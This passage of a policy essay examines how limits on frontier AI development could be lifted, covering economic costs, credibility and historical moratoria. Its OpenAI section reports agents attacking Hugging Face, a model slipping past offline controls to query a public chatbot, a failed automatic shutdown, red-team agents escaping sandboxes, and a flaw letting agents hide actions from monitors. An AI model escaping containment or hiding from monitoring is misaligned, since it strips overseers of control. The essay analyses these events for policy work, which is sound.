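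These reserves give the two countries very different incentives to carry out the threat. China would have a little over half as much compute as the United States before the destruction and a tenth as much afterwards. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the US speed advantage would grow from about 1.3-fold to 3.2-fold. China would therefore have good reason to spare American data centres after an American breach, and the United States would have less to fear from breaking the deal. Reserves that matched the shares in use would remove this problem, but the United States would permanently give up its old advantage.

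Forethought also doubts that the threat would work fast enough. If the extra compute could compress a year's progress into two weeks, five days spent detecting a breach would use up more than a third of that time. Meanwhile, the country that broke the deal could copy its new models and algorithms to a safe place and prepare troops to defend its data centres. With more than two powers, each would have to trust others to act. For example, if Europe put some of its data centres near China, the United States could not destroy them itself.

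Forethought worries most that the injured country would choose not to act. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking, but here it would keep a country from punishing a breach, since that country would lose its own data centres too. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Few leaders would order that unless convinced that a race would be worse, and even a few days of hesitation could decide the outcome.

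One possible fix is to let reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval, but that would remove the chance to catch a mistake along with the hesitation. Even a 1 percent annual chance of a false alarm would add up to nearly 10 percent over ten years. Friedman adds that valuable, exposed data centres invite sabotage and pre-emptive attack, because each side would fear losing them if it waited. Nuclear deterrence is more stable partly because many weapons would survive a first strike. Canada and Mongolia might also refuse to host such targets.

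Plan A may also leave each country less warning time to respond to the other, because publishing algorithms and letting China's share of compute grow would make the two more alike. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months even without copying, compared with 12 months for Gan's usual follower.

### Does a staged exit encourage cheating?

A staged exit reduces what a country can gain by ending the limit early on any one date. In the invented case of a cap on training runs from 2028 to 2030, an immediate exit permits runs 25 times as large on the first day. A country that starts a month early gets that whole increase a month before everyone else. If a stage only triples the cap, starting a month early gains much less.

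But a staged exit prolongs the temptation to break the limit. In the example of a 24-month release after a year's freeze, a country that ignored the cap could train with four times the permitted compute at first and twice as much halfway through, and it would lose this advantage only at the end. An immediate exit would remove the temptation two years earlier, because everyone would be free to use all their chips.

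The date of the first step is at least as important as the number of steps. A secret project can overtake a paused leader only if it has time to catch up before the leader resumes. With Gan's catch-up times, a follower that cheats during a 36-month pause can catch up before the pause ends if it starts before about month 32. In a 24-month pause, it must start before about month 16. In a 12-month pause, even a project that began on the first day would only just catch up by the end. An early first step protects the leader only if it lets the leader advance at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's scenario, that pace takes less than 1 percent of the leader's compute. An early, small first step could discourage cheating while keeping most of the delay.

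A staged exit also gives the other side a more believable response. If the only response to cheating is an all-out race, a government that fears the race may prefer to do nothing. This happens in Gan's model under the scenario's own risks, which include an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race. For the first 6.1 months of the pause, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach, so no amount of monitoring can deter one. Safety research then lowers the danger enough to make the threat of a race credible, but by month 10.4 the catch-up time has shrunk so much that the necessary monitoring is too expensive.

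If the limit were being lifted in stages, a country could respond to another's minor breach by taking the next step early. That would cancel some of the cheater's gain at far less risk than a race, so a government would be more willing to do it. An early step would not be enough against a secret project that was already close to overtaking the country's own developers. The country would then have to lift the limit on them completely or stop the project by other means.

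## How does the manner of exit change the economic cost?

Most of the economic cost of a limit arises while the limit is in force, and a gradual exit usually adds little. The manner of exit affects who bears the cost more than how large it is. An immediate exit favours developers that have chips and money ready, and gives workers the least time to adjust. A slow or uncertain exit is hardest on companies that borrowed heavily because they expected fast growth.

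| Group | Cost while the limit lasts | What an immediate exit adds | What a staged exit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Slower revenue growth, with fixed bills for compute | A rush to release first | A longer wait for full revenue |
| Chipmakers | Fewer orders | A burst of orders they may be unable to fill | Steadier but smaller orders |
| Data-centre owners | Lower rents, while debts stay the same | Higher rents, if they are still solvent | More months of low rents |
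| Customers | Older models | Less compute for their own use, if research takes it back | Later access to the best models |
| Workers | Little, and perhaps a benefit | A sudden jump in what AI can do | More time to change jobs |

### What customers lose

Gan values the services that customers receive each month at the square root of the product of their quality and the compute that serves them, so doubling the compute raises the value by only 41 percent. Quality rises tenfold over the takeoff period. The loss from a policy is the difference in value between these services and those of a company that develops at full speed.

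Comparing policies that begin the same way separates the cost of the exit from the cost of the limit. The first three policies in the table start with a year in which all compute goes to safety research and customers get nothing. The figures for the immediate return follow from Gan's formulas, and the others are Gan's own results.

| Safety-only period | Exit | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years | Risk of catastrophe |
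|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Immediate return | 49% | 3.6% | 12% |
| 12 months | Replay, with spare compute for customers | 51% | 4.7% | 9% |
| 12 months | Replay, with spare compute for safety research | 100% | 13% | 2% |
| 7.5 months | Replay, with compute split between the two | About half | 4.1% | 8% |

If AI development follows its old path a year late instead of returning to it at once, customers receive about one percentage point less in services over five years. They wait longer for better models but meanwhile get 82.5 percent of the compute instead of the usual 45. Using the spare compute for safety research instead reduces services by another eight points but removes most of the remaining risk.

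Part of that expense is insurance against safety research being less productive than the scenario assumes. The 13 percent policy would keep the risk below Gan's monthly ceiling even if productivity were 31 percent lower than assumed. At the assumed productivity, the 4.1 percent policy only just meets the ceiling, and the 4.7 percent policy exceeds it. A government with good evidence that safety research works could therefore choose the 4.1 percent policy and save customers almost nine percentage points.

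The five-year percentages look small because services grow so fast. At full speed, five years of services are worth 13.65 times as much as the first two years, so a 13 percent loss over five years is about 1.8 times everything customers would have received in the first two. A government that faces an election after two years will hear about the loss of half or all of the services from that period, whatever the five-year figure is. Gan's calculation also leaves out the chance that people survive to use the services. If it were included, all four policies would do better than full speed.

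When a pause sends all compute to customers, they instead benefit during the limit and lose at the exit. An immediate return to the usual split lowers the value of their services by a third. The company could avoid this by leaving customers' chips in place and giving research only newly installed ones. With compute doubling every six months, it would return to the usual split in about seven months.

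### Revenue depends on who may release first

AI companies earn most of their money from recent models. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The company told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

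A SemiAnalysis analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) expected no material slowdown in growth from a limit, because companies could go on selling their current models. The analyst could be right even though customers switch to the newest model on offer, because they have less reason to switch if nobody may release a new one.

Lifting the limits for one developer before the others would lead customers to start switching developers again. The first company to release a new model could take a large part of its rivals' revenue within two quarters, even if they released theirs six months later. Freeing developers in order of their safety record would therefore give them a very strong commercial reason both to invest in safety and to lobby the assessors.

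A long limit also gives cheaper competitors time to catch up. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If the limit covered only the leading companies, open models could match those companies' models well before the limit ended, and the leaders would have to compete on price. ChinaTalk predicts that American companies would lose revenue in a slowdown, though it does not assume that Chinese companies would gain it.

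### Debts that keep falling due

Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion through 2045, nearly all of it for data centres and chips, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). About $69.8 billion of that is due in the 12 months after September 2026. Revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $68 billion a year. If a limit froze revenue at that level, Anthropic would fall slightly short of covering the first year of commitments, even before paying salaries.

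The bills then grow. Anthropic owes $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Even if that sum includes the first year's payments, the rest averages nearly $10 billion a month, while monthly revenue is now under $6 billion.

Some of these contracts are flexible. Anthropic can end its deal with SpaceX on 90 days' notice from March, and about $213.8 billion of the total is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits. But Anthropic has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses their capacity. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in a prospectus quoted by CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

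Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September, so it could probably get through a short limit. If the limit lasted longer, its lenders may care more about when the first release comes than when the last one does, because a small early increase in revenue would help pay bills that come due before a large later increase arrives.

If a developer defaulted, the losses would spread to its suppliers. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which a new company borrows money, buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has to cover the difference between 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and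 the lenders would lose $11 billion. A limit on AI development could lower chip resale prices everywhere, so many such guarantees would come due at once.

The Bank of England puts the AI-related exposure of hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, at more than $4 trillion. It warned that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments could come under strain if people expected less revenue from AI, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). Hyperscalers were on course to issue over $305 billion of debt in 2026, Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

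Lenders are worried even without a limit. The bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell below 80 cents on the dollar this autumn, according to Mint's *AI spending vs returns*. The consultancy Gartner estimates that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 and will get at most $3.6 trillion. If a wave of defaults followed a limit, it would be hard to tell how much of it the limit had caused.

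Bankruptcies would not remove the overhang. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* reports that less than 10% of the optical fibre laid in America was in use by 2001. WorldCom and dozens of other telecoms companies collapsed, but their cables stayed in the ground and later carried internet traffic. Chips age much faster than cables, but they would stay useful for a few years, so a richer company could buy a failed one's data centres cheaply and use them when the limit ended. A long limit might therefore leave fewer companies in control of compute.

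Some companies could gain from a limit. On 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei called for a slowdown, an index of chipmakers fell almost 6 percent, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by between 1 and 2 percent. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes an analyst who explains that if progress slows, hyperscalers can stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they have. An exit would reverse these effects, because chipmakers would receive new orders and their customers would have to pay for them.

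The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* reported that Meta was down more than 1.4 percent in early trading. I wouldn't put much weight on one morning's prices, because oil and interest rates were moving as well. The same article quotes an analyst who asked who would pay for all the infrastructure, since leases, debt and power commitments remain even if demand slows.

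### Preparing for a known date

Companies that know the date of an exit can order chips, hire researchers and collect training data in advance.

Chip performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, so a stockpiled chip loses about 3.3 percent of its value each month. With interest at 9 percent a year, buying a month early costs roughly 4 percent of the price, or $400 million for a $10 billion cluster. A company will pay that if it expects to lose more by starting a month after its rivals. Anthropic might well do so, with revenue of nearly $6 billion a month at stake. The cost is lower if the chips can serve customers in the meantime.

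If every developer does this, they bid up the price of the same chips. Large data centres take so long to build that a late surge in orders adds little capacity. A staged exit spreads the orders out, because only part of the compute becomes useful at each step.

According to Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom*, companies spent the autumn of 2026 raising money as if it might not be available later. Oracle had said in June that it would issue no more debt that year, then sold $10 billion of notes and $10 billion of shares. Microsoft borrowed $25 billion in its first bond sale since 2017. The companies were responding to nervous lenders and hostile voters, but a published date for lifting the limits would give them a similar reason to hurry.

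Customers would delay buying an AI system if they expected a coming release to make it obsolete. If a system costs $600,000 to set up and saves $100,000 a month, it takes six months to recover the cost, so a customer would lose money by building it less than six months before such a release. A single large release could therefore reduce sales for months beforehand, while smaller releases give customers less reason to wait each time.

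### When nobody knows the date

Uncertainty about when a limit will end can lead builders to wait, even when a project is profitable on average. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and will be worth $180 million if the limit ends this year or $60 million if it doesn't, with equal chances. Building now earns $20 million on average. Waiting a year, then building only if the limit has ended, earns $80 million half the time. That averages $40 million, or about $36 million at a 10 percent discount rate, so the owner does better by waiting.

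Delays are expensive for companies that have already started building data centres. Some leases let the customer cancel if a data centre opens late, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs*. An owner that stops construction until the government announces a date for lifting the limits may lose its tenant.

This caution has a safety advantage, because fewer new chips mean a smaller overhang. A government can't easily both calm the bond market and keep the overhang small, since the certainty that reassures lenders also encourages stockpiling. Announcing the earliest possible dates for lifting restrictions, as England did in its exit from lockdown, is a compromise. Lenders learn the minimum time the restrictions will last, but developers still can't be sure they'll be able to use chips ordered for those dates.

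### Workers and a tax on deployment

For workers, the danger of an immediate exit is that a few years of progress in automation could arrive in a few months. Suppose the new models can replace 3 percent of workers, and 15 percent of unemployed people find new jobs each month. If all the replaced workers lose their jobs at once, unemployment rises by 3 percentage points. If the losses are spread over two years, it rises by at most about 0.8 points.

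A staged exit reduces the total time people spend out of work, compared with an immediate one, only if jobs are harder to find when many people are looking or if workers use the extra time to retrain. Otherwise the total is the same. Both conditions seem likely to me, but nobody has measured either for a sudden release of AI capability.

Employers may also soften the jump by adopting new models slowly. The Business Times describes a pattern of sudden enthusiasm followed by long plateaus while organisations work out how to use a new tool. But a limit would give them years to reorganise around existing models, and they might then be able to add a better one to their systems quickly.

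In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero proposes a way to control the pace of job losses separately from the pace of AI development. Job losses depend on how intensively employers use AI, which a cap on research compute controls only indirectly. Calero would therefore add a tax on using AI models, with higher rates for more capable models. A government could lift the cap and let developers build stronger models, but set a high tax on their use and lower it every few months. The most valuable uses would go ahead at once, and the rest would follow as the tax fell. The tax would also raise money for displaced workers while revenue from wage taxes was falling.

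The design assumes that stronger models replace workers while weaker ones mostly help them. Calero isn't sure of this and would let the evidence decide. If job losses depend on the total amount of AI use rather than on which models are used, a flat tax is better. If there are no job losses, the government needs no tax. A tool that helps workers can still destroy jobs if it makes a few people so productive that employers need nobody else.

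Calero names two big problems with the tax. Nobody has a good measure of capability to base it on, since the computing power used to answer a query is a poor guide. And if the tax is too high, companies will switch to open-weight models that they can run themselves.

Current prices suggest the second problem is serious. According to Yeni Şafak, the Chinese company Moonshot offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Open models are about four months behind, so a tax that companies could avoid in this way would delay the effects of a new model by roughly four months. Falling prices would also weaken the tax. The price of processing text with AI fell 97 percent between the end of 2024 and the autumn of 2026, halving about every four months. At that rate, a tax that doubled the price would only return it to its level four months earlier.

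The tax would do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because developers could still train dangerous models and run them internally. It might slow them a little because, as Calero points out, lower revenue leaves less money for research.

### Textile quotas left the hard part to the end

Governments have removed limits on production and trade in stages before. For decades, rich countries restricted imports of textiles and clothing with quotas. In 1995 they began removing the quotas over ten years, in four steps that UNCTAD describes.

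| Date | Share of products released | Total released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1995 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 January 1998 | 17% | 33% |
| 1 January 2002 | 18% | 51% |
| 1 January 2005 | 49% | 100% |

The last step was almost as large as the other three together on paper. It was larger in practice, because each step was set as a percentage of a country's 1990 imports and importing countries could choose which products to release first. They started with products that few quotas restricted. SUNS (1997) reported that the plans for the second step would remove no significant restraints. WTO's *Agreement on Textiles and Clothing (ATC)* allowed countries to release products early, but they had little reason to do so. International Trade Administration's *WTO Agreement on Textiles and Clothing (ATC)* (2022) notes that the agreement also made the remaining quotas grow faster. This gave exporters some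 relief in the meantime.

When the last quotas ended, Chinese exports surged. Prices of the Chinese clothing that US quotas had restricted fell by more than a third in 2005, which helped shoppers and hurt competing factories. Within the year, the European Union and the United States had both negotiated new limits with China. The EU limits lasted until the end of 2007 and the US limits until the end of 2008. The effect on jobs is hard to isolate because employment in the American and European industries had been falling for decades.

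Producers had ten years' notice, but most of them saw little change in their own markets until the final day. This gave them more reason to lobby for new protection than to adjust. An AI law could repeat the mistake if it required governments to lift limits on half of all restricted activities by the midpoint. Governments could meet that target by freeing small training runs and specialised models, and leave frontier training for the last day. A better rule would measure each step by how much it changes what developers do.

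### Milk quotas rose slowly

The European Union ended its milk quotas more gradually. It had limited each country's production since 1984, and it raised the quotas by 1 percent a year for five years before abolishing them in 2015. By then, many countries were producing less than their quota, so the exit changed little for them.

In countries where the milk quota still restricted farmers, they prepared for its end. Irish farmers enlarged their herds, and Ireland's milk output rose by more than a tenth in 2015. Average EU milk prices fell by about a third between early 2014 and mid-2016. The end of the quotas was only one reason. Russia had also banned EU dairy products in August 2014, and Chinese demand had weakened. In 2016 the EU paid farmers to produce less. The Netherlands had to shrink its dairy herd because the extra cows produced more phosphate than environmental rules allowed. As for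 jobs, the number of dairy farms was falling before the exit and kept falling afterwards.

Raising milk quotas by 1 percent a year made a meaningful difference because demand and herds grow slowly. Frontier training compute grows far faster, so a cap that rose by 1 percent a year would effectively be a pause, and almost all of the adjustment would come on the day the cap ended, as it did with textiles.

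The Irish herds are probably the better guide to AI, since farmers bought and bred cattle for a date they knew, and developers could likewise order chips ahead of a known date. But textile workers and dairy farmers knew that the quotas protected them and could follow the timetable. Those who stand to lose work when an AI limit ends are spread across the whole economy, and many may not realise that the limit has been protecting their jobs.

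## How does the end of one limit affect whether the next is believed?

Europe and the United States restricted Chinese clothing again within a year of abolishing their textile quotas. A government that lifts a limit on AI may also need another one later, and companies and foreign governments will judge the new limit partly by how the last one ended. If officials dropped the last limit because it had become expensive, companies will expect them to do so again. If officials kept it long after it had served its purpose, fewer people will agree to a new one.

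### Promises that become costly to keep

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained how a sensible government can make promises that nobody believes. Suppose a government announces that it will never pay for flood defences on a flood plain, to keep people from building houses there. People build anyway, because they expect the government to change its mind once the houses exist and protecting them becomes the better choice. This problem, where the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out, is called time inconsistency.

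AI developers can make a compute cap harder to maintain by borrowing heavily to buy chips. A government might promise to keep the cap until assessors are satisfied, but if the cap threatened to bankrupt large companies and hurt their lenders, the government would have a strong reason to lift it early. Developers who foresee this have less reason to borrow cautiously. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit is time-consistent in theory, meaning the government would have no reason to abandon it later, but their model doesn't include lenders the government might want to rescue.

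An invented case shows how such expectations can undermine a limit. A government stops a company's training until the company has fixed a safety problem. The work takes a year and costs $3 billion, and being allowed to train again at the end of that year is worth $5 billion to the company. If the company believes the government will give in by then anyway with probability q, the expected benefit of doing the work is only (1 − q) × $5 billion. When q is above 40 percent, that is less than the $3 billion cost, so the company is better off waiting. If every company waits, nobody meets the conditions, the limit becomes more expensive and the government is more likely to give in.

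The way one limit ends changes q, the company's estimate of the chance that the government will give in, for the next limit. Suppose the company sees a one-in-three chance that the government is soft. A soft government gives in 70 percent of the time and a firm one 10 percent, so the company puts q at 30 percent and does the work. If it then sees the government give in on another limit, q rises to 57 percent, and next time the company waits. If it sees the government hold out, q falls only to 19 percent. With these numbers, giving in once hurts the government's credibility more than holding out once helps it.

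Some supporters of a pause also worry that if a limit ends and no disaster follows, people may conclude that its advocates raised a false alarm, even if the danger was real and the limit gave researchers time to deal with it. The overhang could then speed up progress just as the public stopped listening to warnings. A pause that comes too early, or that produces no useful safety work, can also use up political support and the lead over rivals. These worries are plausible, but nobody has measured how much support a failed limit uses up.

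### The fear that a limit will never end

A limit that can be lifted only with proof of safety will continue by default, because nobody yet knows how to provide that proof. Meanwhile, the overhang grows, so lifting the limit looks more dangerous every year. Other groups may also come to defend the limit for their own reasons, such as protecting jobs.

Germany's nuclear power stations show how a short halt can become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government ordered that the country's seven oldest reactors stay offline for three months. None of them restarted, and the country closed its last reactors in April 2023. But Germany had planned to phase out nuclear power before a new government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, so the halt mostly revived an earlier policy.

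Critics of an indefinite AI pause also argue that it would become oppressive. As training gets cheaper, governments would have to watch more and more people to keep anyone from building powerful AI. A country that broke the ban could become enormously rich, so perhaps only something close to a world government could maintain it for decades. If so, a permanent pause is unlikely, because most governments would probably abandon it before accepting that much surveillance. The AI Futures Project gives even its own Plan A only about a 50% chance of surviving ten years intact.

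Fear that a limit will become permanent can still stop governments from adopting it. If a government values a two-year pause at 10 and a permanent one at −40, it will refuse a pause once it thinks the chance of permanence is above 20 percent. A strict exit condition encourages companies to do the safety work instead of waiting, but it may therefore persuade hesitant governments not to sign.

### OpenAI's halts in 2026

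No government has yet ended a general limit on frontier AI, so the closest examples are the halts that companies imposed on themselves. OpenAI's are the best documented.

The first limit began after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release.

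On 7 August OpenAI decided that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development for safety. Meanwhile, lawmakers in Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office.

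| What stopped | For how long | What OpenAI required before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters, from July | It varied, and many tasks had not resumed by 18 August | Stricter security for each task |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | More secure environments and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date given in August | Evidence from smaller runs that models behaved as intended |
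| All training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models, in September | 11 days | Proof that a security gap was closed, and more attempts to break the system |

The first halt ended in stages. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first, while much of the other work waited. The new monitoring took roughly 20 percent as much compute as the model use it covered. If it flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

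Astra came out in early September, according to UNIAN's *OpenAI призупинила навчання новітніх ШІ-моделей через втрату контролю над ними*, about a month after OpenAI had decided to slow its development. On 20 September another model got around the new controls during an exercise that was supposed to be offline. When its searches for information about a person failed, it reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network filters. It tested the chatbot with a question about France, then sent 18 requests for help with its task, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

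According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run, far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had described a month earlier. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

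This time OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models and published two conditions for resuming. It would first confirm it had closed the gap, then do more red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to break its own defences. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026).

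OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and gave them code and hints. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, which let them leave their test environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

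OpenAI itself judged that it was safe to resume training and did so on 1 October, but it did not publish this account until 23 October. By then outsiders had new reasons for doubt. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

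These events give outsiders more reason to believe that OpenAI will stop than that it will know when to resume. It halted work twice in three months, at considerable cost, and the second time it stated its conditions for resuming before it had met them. But the safeguards it put in place during the first halt failed about a month after it announced them. The second halt lasted 11 days, and nobody outside the company has confirmed that this was long enough.

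In August, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would act unilaterally until the whole field agreed on safety standards. Some observers were sceptical from the start. A commenter on *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* asked whether the company was really pausing only some of its training, and only for two weeks. Without outside checks, it is hard to distinguish a short pause that achieved its purpose from one staged for publicity.

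### What the companies promise

OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out safeguards. The company slowed down when the rule first applied, then announced that it would revise the framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considers the original, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. OpenAI may be right, and the August controls were stricter than the earlier ones. But when a company rewrites a rule just as the rule starts to constrain it, outsiders have trouble telling whether the change improves the rule or weakens it.

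OpenAI makes a more general promise to respond to any unacceptable safety risk, including by slowing or stopping work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. This covers more kinds of danger than the old threshold, but OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken the promise.

OpenAI's framework lets the company loosen its own rules in response to a rival's release. In the 2025 version, this exception covered even models with critical risk, according to TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*. The previous version had barred the release of anything above medium risk. OpenAI said in 2025 that before relaxing its requirements, it would confirm that the danger had really changed and announce the decision publicly. A company that adopts an exception like this at least discloses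 when its promise will no longer hold. But if several companies adopt one, a release by the least careful of them can free all the others from their commitments.

Anthropic once promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to keep them safe. According to Axios, it rolled back that commitment in February 2026 and kept a narrower promise to delay development only if it had a significant lead. In mid-August it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 2 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had temporarily paused some advanced training.

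Anthropic paused after weakening its promise to do so, while OpenAI slowed down under a written rule, so written commitments are evidently not the only thing that makes companies stop. They matter more for resuming, because a company without one can restart whenever it thinks it is ready, as Anthropic can in its current delay.

The case for resuming development also gets stronger as AI becomes more dangerous. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against other AI, though Pachocki warns against using this argument to excuse recklessness. Discovering that a model is very good at hacking is a reason both to pause and to build a better defender. A company that wants to end a pause early will nearly always be able to argue that it needs to build better defences.

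### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The group worried, for example, about giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975, scientists at the Asilomar conference in California agreed that most of the work could proceed with precautions matched to its risk.

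The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment for NIH-funded research and banned the most dangerous experiments. As evidence grew that the risks were smaller than feared, NIH relaxed the rules in several rounds, starting in 1978. By the early 1980s, most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions.

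This exit satisfied many scientists, but not everyone who lived near their laboratories. Two weeks after NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It let them go ahead in early 1977, after a board of local residents studied the question and recommended extra conditions. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the field, but none became law.

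Scientists later treated the moratorium as a model. In 2015 Berg and others who had been at Asilomar helped to organise a similar call for restraint in editing the genes of human embryos. The Chinese biologist He Jiankui still announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake.

The gradual exit probably helped the moratorium's reputation. NIH kept its advisory committee, which later reviewed proposals for gene therapy, and it could cite accumulated experience each time it relaxed a rule. It also helped that NIH funded much of the research and could withdraw the money, and that the danger turned out to be small. If a laboratory had caused an epidemic after the same exit, people would probably remember Asilomar as a warning.

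### Gain-of-function research

Some experiments make a virus more dangerous or help it spread, often to learn how a pandemic might start. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for these experiments, known as gain-of-function research, on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later allowed ten of them to continue.

It ended in December 2017, after a formal risk assessment, public meetings and advice from a national biosecurity board. On paper this was a careful exit. A permanent framework replaced the temporary ban and required a government panel to review the riskiest proposals before NIH funded them.

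The reviews were secret. In early 2019 journalists revealed that the panel had approved two influenza projects without a public announcement. The public health experts Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby objected that the government would not explain why it considered the benefits worth the risk. They objected before the Covid-19 pandemic, so this is fairly direct evidence that the way the pause ended had damaged trust, at least among specialists who were already worried.

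Later restrictions are harder to connect to the exit. The government announced a broader policy in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until another policy was ready. By then the dispute over whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory had changed the politics. The secrecy after 2017 gave critics of the old system a good argument, but new restrictions would probably have come even without it.

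### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. They had not agreed on any inspections, so each relied on the others' word. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any tests in advance.

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest explosion ever made. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have been preparing while the negotiations continued. The United States resumed underground tests in mid-September and atmospheric tests the following April.

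After the nuclear testing moratorium ended, President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States had learned enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". His main complaint was that the Soviet Union had gained a head start by preparing in secret, which a limit on tests alone could not prevent. A country that stockpiled chips and training data during an AI pause could gain a similar advantage without breaking any rule.

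Yet the next limit came less than two years after this speech. In 1963 the three countries banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on the inspections needed to detect them reliably. US military leaders supported the treaty on condition that the country kept up its laboratories, its monitoring and its readiness to resume atmospheric tests.

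The abrupt end of the moratorium therefore seems to have changed the terms of the next limit without making agreement impossible. Other events, especially the Cuban missile crisis and public fear of radioactive fallout, probably did more to bring about the treaty. If a limit on AI broke down in a similar way, governments would probably demand more inspection and larger reserves of compute. They might also limit only what they could easily verify, as the 1963 treaty did by leaving underground testing unrestricted.

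### Making the next limit easier to believe

Fixing the exit conditions in advance makes it harder for a government to give in quietly. The conditions have to be specific enough that a developer could fail to meet them. In September, OpenAI promised additional red-teaming, but any amount would have fulfilled that promise. The company could have stated how many agents would attack the system, for how long, and what result would keep training on hold.

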